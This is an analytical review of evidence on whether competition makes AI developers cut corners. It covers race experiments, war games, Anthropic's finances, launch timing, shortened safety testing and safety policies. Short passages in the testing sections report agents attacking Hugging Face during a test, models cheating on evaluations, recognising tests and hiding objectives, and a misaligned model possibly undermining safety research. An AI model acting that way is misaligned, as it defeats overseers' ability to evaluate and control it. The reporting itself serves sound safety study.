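Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two predictions, that players would be more careful at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that players' taste for risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither. Players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups (t = −0.01, p = 1). The coin flip they chose, which was the measure of their taste for risk, barely predicted how they played. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) reported a correlation of −0.015 in *Humans Are More Diverse*, a follow-up that used the same data.

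Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group after seeing that early behaviour did not fit their model. Its players chose Unsafe about 64% of the time. They differed from the other groups by about a third of a standard deviation, a small to moderate effect that barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.049 against each group, after correction for multiple comparisons). One caption in the paper reverses the direction of this difference, but the averages are clear.

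Even this modest effect of risk is doubtful. The test treated the two players in a pair as independent, although they reacted to each other. The three groups also played on different dates and came from different places. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group but 23% of the 60% group. In regressions that allowed for the pairing and controlled for nationality, age and sex, the differences between the groups were no longer significant.

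The finding in the paper's title comes from an exploratory analysis, which the researchers chose after seeing that their predictions had failed. They examined 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards. In their fullest model, a player who had just chosen Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if the rival had just chosen Unsafe (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead cut that player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048). Such a player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe when level would have about a 43% chance one step ahead and a 57% chance one step behind.

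The evidence that falling behind makes players more likely to choose Unsafe is fragile. If the model leaves out each player's first-round choice, the effect of position is no longer significant (p = 0.113). The effect also depends on the player's previous choice. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the coefficients add up to a small positive number, so those who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. The pattern appears mainly among players who had been playing safely, so "falling behind drives unsafe development" is too broad a summary.

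The evidence that players copied their rivals is stronger, but it also depends on the method. The regression that Fernández Domingos and Han planned in advance gives each pair its own baseline level of Unsafe play. In that model, the coefficient for the rival's last move drops to 0.28 and narrowly misses significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may be due to some pairs having played Unsafe more often than others throughout.

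The players were also much less predictable than theory suggests. Fernández Domingos and Han built a model in which successful strategies spread by imitation. According to Pham and colleagues, its main version predicts Unsafe play 99% of the time at a maximum risk of 10%, 98% at 60% and only 2% at 90%. The real players barely changed their behaviour between 60% and 90%. The model came closer to the data only when Fernández Domingos and Han added a lot of random behaviour. Economic models that assume people calculate precisely could therefore be wrong about how sharply they respond to danger, at least when the players are inexperienced and the stakes are low.

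### Cause and effect

An experiment can show the effects of whatever the researchers assign at random. Here they set the maximum risk, but the players' own choices determined who was ahead. Players who prefer Unsafe move faster, so they tend to lead. Pham and colleagues found that winners had chosen Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. To isolate the effect of falling behind, researchers would have to give randomly chosen players a head start.

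Every player also had a rival, so the experiment shows only how people behave once they are competing. To show whether competition makes people less careful, it would have needed a comparison group that developed the same technology alone. Fernández Domingos and Han nevertheless recommend policies that reduce competitive pressure. They suggest future experiments with monitoring, liability and coordinated slowdowns, which would test that advice more directly.

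The setback in this game also differs from the disasters that worry people about AI, because it hurts only the player who wins or ties, so a player can be safer behind. When the maximum risk is 90%, the best of the strategies that Fernández Domingos and Han compared is to start with Safe and then copy the rival's last move. Against a reckless rival, this keeps the player half a step behind and out of danger. A company that falls behind in AI is not protected from its competitor's accident, and neither is the public. The game therefore leaves out the externality that drives much of the economic theory.

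The game also leaves out the investors, lawyers and reputation that a company's board has to consider. Players could earn a bonus of at most £5, and they decided alone without knowing who their rival was, whereas executives can talk to rivals and regulators before they decide. Some of the missing pressures favour speed and others favour caution, so the experiment could overstate or understate how much companies rush. The release records of companies that fell behind are better evidence of how companies behave.

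### The same race with AI players

In a follow-up, Pham and colleagues, whose team included both Fernández Domingos and Han, recalculated the main coefficients from the original data and got nearly identical results. This rules out a simple error in the analysis, but it was not an independent replication. Testing whether the findings hold up would require a new group of participants.

Pham and colleagues also had AI models play the race. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with humans at 56%. Individual people varied far more than the copies of any one AI model, so a model with an average close to the human one doesn't necessarily play like a person.

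Being behind had no consistent effect on the AI players. In races with three to five companies, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 20% of decisions when it was leading and 33% when it was last. When the instructions described its company's executive as highly tolerant of risk, it instead chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). Pham and colleagues suggest that this reversal may occur because frequent Unsafe choices put a company in the lead. Rank made little difference to the choices of GPT-5.4-nano, another OpenAI model.

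The instructions mattered much more. Changing the description of the executive from the most cautious to the most risk-tolerant raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Simulated executives of this kind are poor evidence about real ones, both because their choices depend so heavily on the instructions and because it is unclear how well AI players follow the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would affect the race only 22% of the time.

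### Role-playing games

Role-playing games can include much of what the race experiment left out, such as negotiations, governments and unexpected events, but they make it harder to tell what caused an outcome. The best-documented example is Intelligence Rising, in which players play the United States, China and AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. An early description, *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), listed several purposes for such a game, including exploring plausible futures, educating players and promoting "shared visions for beneficial AI". These aims can conflict, because a game that teaches players to worry about races isn't a neutral test of whether races happen.

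In 2024, facilitators published an analysis of 43 games held over four years. In their experience, races between players tended to make the simulated world less stable. Players often reached international agreements, but these were hard to maintain. Cybersecurity was repeatedly important, and sudden crises could change the direction of a game. The facilitators had seen many more games than any single player, so their account is useful for spotting patterns. But they ran the games themselves, had no comparison group, and used rules that determined what a race could lead to.

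Later games have involved more senior players, but they mostly examine how governments would respond to a crisis. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France that each put 15 to 20 senior officials in the role of cabinet members facing a simulated AI emergency. In the United States, *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a "Robot Insurgency" scenario for the research organisation RAND. The players acted as the president's most senior national security advisers and had to recommend a response.

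The scenario in *Responding to the Unknown*, from the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, came closer to the subject of racing. It combined a possible loss of control at a frontier AI company with signs that China might have built AGI. The players, mostly in the roles of US government departments and agencies, had to coordinate a response with incomplete information. Such an exercise can reveal gaps in a government's plans, but it offers little evidence on how a company would weigh a launch date against another month of testing, because no player has to make that choice.

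Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, described a different kind of game in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. About a dozen people played out a future in which AI improves as fast as in the forecast *AI 2027*, with superhuman AI by the end of 2027. Adler played an AI that had escaped human control, and another player represented everyone working on AI safety. The game changed Adler's mind, which shows how persuasive a simulation can be, but the players had no way to test its assumption about how fast AI would improve.

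The starting assumptions can also determine how a game ends. One participant compared two sessions of an AI Futures exercise. In one, the US government was competent and deeply worried about AI, and the humans won easily by agreeing to a pause. In the other, the Chinese government was the competent and worried one instead, and the AIs won easily. The participant attributed this to China having much less leverage than the United States. In the second session, the people playing the AI companies acted as they expected real companies to act, so the result depended on those expectations and could not show whether they were right.

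## Release dates, revenue and rivals' launches

Competition gives a company a reason to hurry only if launching sooner earns it more. The best public evidence comes from Anthropic, which had to disclose its finances before selling shares to the public. Its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), appeared on 26 October, and an amendment of 2 November added unaudited results for July to September. Anthropic wrote both documents to attract investors, but it could face lawsuits over misleading figures, so the documents deserve more trust than most of what AI companies publish about themselves.

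### Why a new model earns money quickly

More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came from models less than six months old, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. The filing's wording, which appears in OnlyCFO's *Anthropic’s S-1*, is slightly stricter because it refers to model versions released in the six months to 30 September. A sale on 1 July counted only if the customer was using a version released since 1 April, and so at most three months old.

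Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, put revenue for the quarter at $16.96 billion, so the new versions brought in more than $13.5 billion. Anthropic would have kept some of that revenue without the launches, because many customers would have gone on using an older Claude. The company also reported "net revenue retention" of about 900%. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* explains that customers who spent $100 a year earlier now spend about $900, after allowing for those who left. Customers seem to change models often but stay with the company. How much revenue a late launch would lose depends on how many customers would leave or spend less while they waited, which neither figure measures.

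Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reported that about $3.8 billion of Anthropic's $4.6 billion revenue in 2025 came from customers who pay for what they use, and the rest came from subscriptions. Many customers have no long-term contract and can cut their spending at any time, according to Muppidi and Hirsch (2026), in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*. The five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of 5% each, so losing even one would hurt.

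If a new model would raise Anthropic's sales by 10%, a month's delay would cost about $565 million in revenue at the third quarter's sales level. That is almost exactly the company's operating loss for the whole quarter. The 10% is hypothetical, but the example shows why a month's delay can look expensive to an executive.

A short product life also means the company must keep paying for replacements. OnlyCFO points out that Anthropic counts model development as research rather than as a cost of sales. Most software companies do the same, but they can usually sell a product for several years. If Anthropic counted half of its research spending as a cost of sales, its gross margin (the share of revenue left after those costs) would have been about 55.5% in the first half of 2026. OnlyCFO chose that share arbitrarily, to show how much Anthropic's apparent profitability depends on this accounting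 choice.

Some investors think customers are harder to dislodge than this suggests. *Anthropic* (2026), by the research firm PitchBook, estimates that a lead on benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) has a half-life of six to 12 months, while switching costs last longer. Businesses have built Claude Code into the systems they use to test software and comply with regulations, so replacing it takes more than choosing another model. If PitchBook is right, winning a customer early is worth more, as in Choi and colleagues' model of early release. But a company that already has those customers can also risk launching its next model a little late.

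Anthropic's third quarter is a rough test of how much revenue growth a company loses when its models fall behind rivals'. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported slower growth and a return to an operating loss. Revenue grew by 47%, down from about 145% in the second quarter. thezvi blamed models that compared poorly with those of OpenAI and others, and expected the newer Claude Opus 5.5 to restore growth, but also mentioned claims that customers use less AI in the summer. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* raised the possibility that demand for Claude Code and similar products is close to saturation. The percentages also exaggerate the slowdown, because Anthropic was growing from a larger base. It added about $6.8 billion in quarterly revenue in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third.

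Anthropic also warned investors, TechCentral.ie reported, that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less constrained rivals. This direct admission that safety can be a competitive disadvantage is limited evidence, because it comes from a list of risk factors, where companies mention almost anything that might reduce their profits so that shareholders can't later complain that nobody warned them. TechCentral.ie gives no estimate of the size of the slowdown, but The Indian Express notes that Anthropic disclosed one actual case, a delay in training a powerful model because of security concerns.

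### Payments that don't depend on sales

Anthropic has promised to pay for computing power long before it knows how much its customers will use. Reuters reported that Anthropic had $54.6 billion in non-cancelable commitments at the end of 2025 and more than $417 billion in long-term commitments by early 2026. The total was $895.4 billion in the amended filing and $900.9 billion in a later one, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* adds that Anthropic may owe another $150 billion to $175 billion under arrangements with no fixed amount.

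Anthropic could still get out of some of these contracts. Muppidi and Hirsch counted up to $807 billion in the October filing, but noted that Anthropic can end a deal with SpaceX from 2027 with 90 days' notice. *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата*, a report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa based on Reuters, gave a narrower total of at least $518 billion over ten years. Anthropic either cannot cancel about 80% of that or must pay it regardless of how much capacity it uses. The fixed part was therefore probably a little over $400 billion in October.

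About half of the $900.9 billion in Anthropic's computing contracts falls due by the end of 2030, or roughly $106 billion a year if spread evenly. At the third quarter's rate, Anthropic's annual sales would be $68 billion, so they would have to grow by more than half just to cover these contracts. The company is in no immediate danger of missing a payment, since it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, before it sold any shares to the public.

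Fixed payments make delay more costly when a company has spare capacity, because unused chips cost the same as chips that serve customers. In the third quarter Anthropic probably had more work than its own capacity could handle. Rijo reported that the company's operating loss came mainly from $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity booked years ahead, and from $2 billion in non-cash charges for a donation scheme. Launching a more popular model sooner would have added to the rental bill. Fixed payments should therefore put more pressure on Anthropic to release models quickly over the next few years, as the capacity it has already ordered comes into service.

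### Price cuts

Companies can also respond to rivals by cutting prices. In July 2026, according to TechCentral.ie, OpenAI cut the price of one flagship model by 80%, and in September Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20%. Anthropic may have been responding to OpenAI, but it also faced competition from cheap open models, which anyone can download and modify. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that open models trail closed ones by only about four months on average.

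The investment research company Morningstar calculated that the price of processing a given amount of text, at a given level of performance, fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in October 2026. Competition probably explains only part of this 97% drop, because serving customers also became cheaper. OnlyCFO found that Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure per dollar of revenue fell by 81% between early 2025 and the second quarter of 2026.

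Morningstar's comparison holds performance constant, so a developer that doesn't improve its model must keep cutting its price. A developer with a better model can charge extra until others match it. If that takes only four months, the developer has to earn most of the extra profit soon after launch.

Customers can react to price within months. On Vercel, a platform that routes developers' requests to models from many companies, open models handled 13% of the text in April 2026 and more than half in August. Anthropic still took nearly two thirds of the money spent there. Developers had apparently moved a lot of routine work to cheaper models and kept paying for Claude where quality mattered more.

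A company can compete by cutting prices without changing any release date. But lower prices also reduce revenue from existing models, which makes the next launch more important. Growth in use may offset some of that loss. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, said that even a 90% price cut would not shrink total spending on AI if use kept growing at its current pace.

Competition also gives the leader a reason to hold a model back, because rivals can learn from a model once they can use it. According to Mint, Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. These customers probably included other AI developers that trained their own models on Claude's answers. That share would be roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion over the first nine months of the year.

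### How often the lead changes

Epoch AI's table of leading models shows 17 changes of lead between February 2024 and June 2026. The median leader kept its place for about seven weeks. That is much shorter than PitchBook's figure of six to 12 months for the half-life of a benchmark lead, but a model that narrowly loses first place can remain almost as attractive to customers. A new leader may also come from the same company as the old one, so the 17 changes may overstate how often rivals overtook each other.

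Some launches come close together. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day, 5 February 2026. Qi, whose model of release timing predicts such clusters, considers November 2025 the most striking case. OpenAI began releasing GPT-5.1 on 12 November, xAI released Grok 4.1 on 17 November, Google released Gemini 3 Pro the next day, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November. By Qi's own dates, the first and last launches were 12 days apart, although Qi describes them as four frontier models within six days.

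Chance alone produces more same-day launches than one might expect. Suppose five companies each launch six notable models a year, independently and on random working days. Any given pair would share a launch day about once in seven years, but five companies make ten pairs, so an average year would have one or two shared days. Real companies tend to avoid Fridays and holidays, which makes overlap more likely still. A single same-day launch is therefore very weak evidence that one company was reacting to another.

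The cluster of November 2025 is harder to attribute to chance. At the same rate of six launches each, four companies would all launch within 12 days of each other by chance about once every five or six years. That figure overstates how unlikely the cluster was, because Qi chose the most crowded fortnight afterwards. A common cause could also explain the timing without any company reacting to a rival.

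### Three reactions to a rival

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Google's managers soon declared a code red. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 and opened it to the public in March. The company already had much of the technology. It had presented LaMDA, the language model behind Bard's first version, in May 2021 but had not offered it as a general product.

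The code red is direct evidence that Google's managers saw ChatGPT as an emergency. The evidence that ChatGPT made Google release a chatbot sooner is largely the order of events. It is still a strong inference, because Google had held back a working system for well over a year and then launched a product within four months of ChatGPT's success. ChatGPT seems to have changed Google's willingness to release a chatbot more than its ability to build one.

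In the second case, OpenAI was responding to Google. Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, Altman declared a code red over it in early December, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. According to Qi, Altman took resources away from other planned products to speed up the next release. This account is better evidence than the dates alone because it describes a decision Altman made in response to a named competitor.

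Qi also cites industry sources who described models going to the public "without a lot of holding time", and writes that OpenAI went ahead although employees had asked for delays. If the account is accurate, it is the clearest sign in the three cases that rivalry shortened the time before a release. But Qi doesn't name the sources and uses the episode to illustrate a theory. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters at the launch that the code red had brought in extra resources but was not the reason GPT-5.2 came out that week. She had an obvious interest in denying that the company had rushed. Still, only 23 days separated Gemini 3 Pro from GPT-5.2, far too few to develop a frontier model from scratch, so OpenAI must have started work before Google's launch. That launch could have affected the final weeks of work and the choice of date.

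The third case, OpenAI's attempt at the Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, involved research rather than a product. Hindustan Times reported that people inside OpenAI saw their claimed solution as a victory in a commercial race. The reporters state directly that rumours about Anthropic motivated the attempt, so the link doesn't depend on comparing dates, but they don't name a witness for it. No customer received the model as a result. The episode suggests that a belief about a rival's progress, true or not, can be enough to redirect a company's work, much like the "fear of missing out" in Choi and colleagues' model.

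The companies' plans to sell shares show how misleading dates can be. Hindustan Times reported that in June 2026 Anthropic announced it was on a path towards recursive self-improvement, three days after filing confidential paperwork for its share sale. Less than a week later, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist published a similar post, and OpenAI said the same day that it had filed its own paperwork. OpenAI could hardly have prepared a share sale in a week, so at most it chose the day of its announcement in response to Anthropic. Rivalry could also lead OpenAI to wait. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reported in October that OpenAI planned to delay its listing until 2027 to see how investors received Anthropic's.

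### Other explanations for close launches

AI companies rely on a few chip suppliers. If a new generation of chips reaches several AI companies in the same season, they may all finish larger models a few months later. This could explain why launches cluster within a quarter, but it can't explain launches on the same day, since training and testing times vary too much.

Conferences and holidays could explain why launches come closer together. Companies like to present new products at their own conferences, and they have reasons to avoid major holidays. US Thanksgiving fell on 27 November in 2025, three days after the last launch in the cluster that Qi describes, so each company may have wanted to finish before the holiday. Launches should cluster in the same weeks every year if conferences and holidays are the main cause, but the clusters should move with the first launch if companies are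 reacting to each other.

Faster research can shorten the gaps between launches even without rivalry, and it would also cause more launches to fall on the same day by chance. If each company doubled its number of launches but still chose its dates at random, the expected number of shared launch days would quadruple. The lead would also change more often, especially when the best models are so close that almost any new one can take first place. The 17 lead changes in Epoch AI's table are therefore what one would expect from several strong companies making rapid progress, whether or not they rush.

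There seems to be no published statistical study of whether frontier developers move their release dates in response to rivals. Qi comes closest, listing testable predictions but supporting them with examples rather than statistical analysis. One prediction is that gaps between releases shrink as competition increases. Qi notes that 29 months passed between OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, but only four between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both gaps are between OpenAI models, and the second ended in March 2023, the month Google opened Bard to the public, so the gaps provide little evidence about the effect of having several close competitors.

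Qi also predicts that a company with a large improvement will wait longer before releasing it, to make the most of its advantage, while a company with a small one will release quickly before rivals catch up. This prediction is more useful because shared chips and holidays would not produce the same pattern. Researchers could test it by comparing the size of each improvement on a capability index with the time since the company's previous launch. But large improvements usually take longer to develop, so researchers would also need to know when each model was ready.

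A stronger design would start with launches that rivals didn't expect. One possible example is DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025, which Qi says led companies across the industry to speed up. Researchers could predict each competitor's next launch date from its earlier record and check whether the actual launch came sooner. They would have few events to study, and they could miss a company that kept to its date but released a less finished model. Internal launch calendars would be much better evidence, because they would show what date a company had planned before its rival's launch and whether it changed that date afterwards.

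## Testing time, safety spending and written safety policies

A company can keep to its launch date and still cut the safety work that should come before it. Release records can't show such cuts, but outsiders can look at how long testers get with a model, how much staff and computing power a company gives to safety, and what its written policies allow when a rival is less careful.

### From months to days

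On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that staff and testing groups had recently had only days to evaluate new models, and that the tests had become less thorough, according to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that testers had six months with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, but only days with o3, which it was about to release.

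The newspaper's sources said that OpenAI was hurrying to keep up with competitors such as Meta, Google and xAI. One person testing o3 gave a slightly different reason. Outsource Accelerator quotes this tester as saying that OpenAI wanted the model out faster because "there is more demand for it", which the tester called reckless. A company without rivals might also hurry to meet demand. The sources were anonymous, and employees who think the tests are adequate have less reason to talk to a reporter. Still, eight sources is a lot for a story like this, and OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, which does not contradict the claim that testing had become shorter.

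The six months spent testing GPT-4 may be an unfair standard for later tests. If they ended at the model's release, they began around September 2022, before ChatGPT came out and Google declared its code red. That timing fits the view that competition shortened later tests. But GPT-4 was also unfamiliar, and its testers had to invent many of their methods, which they could reuse by 2025. Still, Windows Central reported that testers discovered some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only after two months. A test lasting a few days would have missed them unless the testers already knew what to look for.

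The reports also describe specific shortcuts, which are more informative than the number of days spent testing. OpenAI had committed to testing specially trained versions of its models. For example, testers might give a model extra training on biology to find out how much it could help someone make a weapon. Without this training, a model may do badly at the task or refuse it, even though a determined criminal could get much more out of it. These tests need special data, outside experts and computing time, so a company in a hurry has an obvious reason to skip them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had run them only on older, less capable models. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, warned that the company might therefore be underestimating the worst risks.

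Another complaint was that OpenAI sometimes tested an intermediate version of a model and then kept developing it before release. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI answered that the tested and released versions were nearly identical. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Other companies besides OpenAI faced such complaints. In May 2025, a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles said that AI companies were taking more and more shortcuts in safety testing. Its reporters spoke to more than a dozen AI professionals, including former employees of the companies. Google had released Gemini 2.5 that March without a model card, the document that describes a model's limits and dangers, and still hadn't published one weeks later. Customers therefore started using the model without access to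 the test results, though the delay doesn't prove that Google skipped any tests.

CNBC also described a failure that more testing time would not have prevented, because testers had noticed the problem before release. In April 2025 OpenAI released a model even though some of its expert testers had said its behaviour felt "off". The company later admitted that this was the wrong decision.

### Outside testers in 2026

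In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some outside testers were getting far less time before a release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Axios didn't say how many testers or which companies this affected, and it printed no company's reply on testing time. The Axios report and the Financial Times story don't show a trend, because Axios covers outside testers across the industry, while the Financial Times also covers OpenAI's own staff.

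The people Axios named do testing for a living or used to, so they have an interest in more of it. They also have a reason not to criticize the companies publicly. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, pointed out that companies give testers access voluntarily, so testers have to "stay on their good side". He attributed the short testing periods and limited access to that dependence. If he is right, outside testers may complain less in public than their experience justifies.

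Testers also often share a single connection to the model, with a cap on usage. Suppose five testers share a connection that allows 1,000 requests an hour, and one run of a hacking test takes 500 requests. Each tester can complete about 48 runs in five days, or about 200 in three weeks. If the model does something dangerous in 2% of runs, a tester with five days has a 38% chance of never seeing it. With three weeks, that chance falls to about 2%.

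Good tests are also becoming more expensive. EquiStamp, a company that evaluates AI models, received a request for a harder version of a popular hacking test, in which a model must find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. A test that uses 20 of them could therefore cost up to $2 million to build.

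Testing time before release is also becoming a worse measure of safety effort, because a model can do harm long before its release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a safety test. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argued that outside testing should therefore begin during training. OpenAI has moved some way in that direction. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, says that the company now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to release. It also says that the new requirements slow down releases.

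### Can automation make shorter tests better?

OpenAI's argument about automation is strong. In the example above, a tester with sole use of the connection could complete 240 runs in five days, which is more than a tester sharing it could complete in three weeks. Software can also run overnight, repeat old tests on every new version, and try thousands of variations on a request that a model should refuse. A company that automated its tests well could shorten testing and find more faults.

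Automation works best when testers already know what they are looking for. Some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities took two months to find, which suggests that people also need time to get to know a model and think of new things to try. A company that automates routine tests would probably learn more than before if it gave its experts the time saved, but it might not if it used that time to launch earlier.

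Models can also undermine the tests. Chan told Axios that they increasingly cheat and recognise when they are being evaluated. Running a test more often doesn't help if the model behaves well only because it has noticed the test. Anthropic warned its investors about a similar problem, saying that its models had become better at hiding their objectives and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Its models also do a growing share of its safety research, so a misaligned model could damage the work meant to detect it. This is another of the prospectus's cautious risk factors, but it contradicts the idea that AI will simply make safety testing faster and better.

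### What a share of computing power means

OpenAI made the best-known promise of resources for safety in July 2023, when it said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to working out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. A new Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, would do much of the work. In May 2024, after both leaders had resigned, OpenAI broke up the team and reassigned its remaining staff, about 25 people.

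Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team had never received close to that much. His sources were about six people familiar with the team's work, who all spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. They said that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused the team's requests for extra chips, and that the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas. Leike had said publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute". OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions.

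The promise was so vague that it's hard to say exactly how far OpenAI fell short. One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. OpenAI had also promised the computing power to the problem rather than to this one team, and expected other teams to contribute, so it could have counted their work too. It never offered a clear way of calculating the total.

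Even if OpenAI had kept its promise in full, the computing power it set aside for safety would have become a smaller share of its total as that total grew. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and doubled its total every year. The 20 units it promised would be 20% of the total at the start but only 2.5% three years later. A company that wants its safety work to keep up with its models would also have to promise a share of its future computing power.

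Kahn's report is good evidence that OpenAI put other work ahead of this research, but weaker evidence that it did so because of rivals. Chips were scarce, so even a company without competitors would have had to choose between safety research, training and paying customers. Five of the sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman and then took him back. Sutskever, the team's most powerful advocate, had voted for the dismissal and then stopped coming to work. Office politics may therefore explain part of what looks like competitive pressure, though another source said the trouble had started much earlier.

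Two more recent percentages from OpenAI are also easy to misread. In September 2026 the company reportedly told MIT Technology Review that it had moved 5 to 10% of its computing power to safety work. Safety's total share can't be calculated from this figure without knowing its share before the move. A month earlier, the company estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new monitoring system uses computing power equal to about 20% of the computing power it monitors. This estimate covers inference, the running of models that have already had some training. The system would use 5% of OpenAI's total computing power if the company monitored a quarter of that total, and 2% if it monitored a tenth.

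The monitoring figure does represent a real commitment of computing power, which OpenAI made quickly. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI didn't apply this kind of monitoring to every training run and test in which a model could use tools. It now requires the monitoring for its more capable models. The accident seems to have prompted a change that years of worry about accidents had not. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that Andrew Freedman, of the AI safety group Fathom, thought the effort looked genuine but that its future would depend partly on market pressure.

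Comparing these percentages between companies is even riskier, because companies may define safety work differently. One may count training a model to follow instructions as safety work, while another counts it as product development. Some may include security guards and content filters, and others only research. A smaller share can also amount to more computing, since 5% of a huge computing budget may exceed 20% of a modest one. Staff numbers have the same weaknesses, and they mean less each year as AI models take over more of the research.

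A limit on one model may also change a company's total effort very little. After OpenAI put stricter controls on its Astra models in August 2026, the computing power it gave them fell by 59.2% within a week. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, other models took up about 85% of what Astra lost, which raised their own use by 17.2%. These percentages imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the combined computing power, and that the combined amount fell by only a little over 2%.

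This resembles the result in Gan's model, where firms used an extra margin of safety to speed up their capability research. But a company can use its less powerful models for safety research too, and OpenAI said it was moving safety and alignment work into its new secure systems first. The figures show that chips rarely stay idle for long, but not what OpenAI used them for.

### Promises that depend on rivals

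A safety framework binds a company only as tightly as its exceptions allow. OpenAI and Anthropic have both written down how a rival's conduct could change their own:

| Document | Effect of a rival's conduct |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter (2018) | OpenAI stops competing and starts helping if a safety-conscious project gets close to AGI first |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) | Anthropic could loosen its limits in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state's reckless development |
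| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2024 version) | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passes a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 (2026) | Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead |

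A rival's progress leads to more restraint only in OpenAI's charter, which gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. OpenAI itself would decide whether a rival met this condition and whether the rival's values were good enough. Anthropic seems an obvious candidate, since its founders left OpenAI because of worries about safety, but the two companies compete harder than ever.

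Anthropic's original policy of September 2023 defined levels of danger, modelled on the safety levels of biological laboratories, and the safeguards each would require. If its models became dangerous faster than it could protect them, Anthropic would pause training until its safeguards caught up. The policy made a narrow exception for emergencies, which Anthropic said it would use only in consultation with governments. The 2024 version widened the exception to cover cases where another frontier developer was careless, though Anthropic promised in such cases to admit the danger openly and press the US government to regulate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general pledge to pause and relied more on published safety plans and risk reports.

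OpenAI's policy works similarly, sorting dangerous capabilities into "High", which requires safeguards before release, and "Critical", which also requires them during development. The company added its clause on competitors in version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025, four days after the Financial Times story about shorter tests. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the line "we may adjust our requirements", including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. The same update removed persuasion, including a model's ability to spread disinformation, from the framework's tracked risks and left it to OpenAI's usage policies and monitoring.

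The Decoder noted that OpenAI may use the clause only if the change doesn't increase the overall level of risk. OpenAI itself would judge that level. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company also promised to check that the danger had really changed, announce any adjustment, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. The promise to announce adjustments is the most useful to outsiders because they can check whether OpenAI keeps it.

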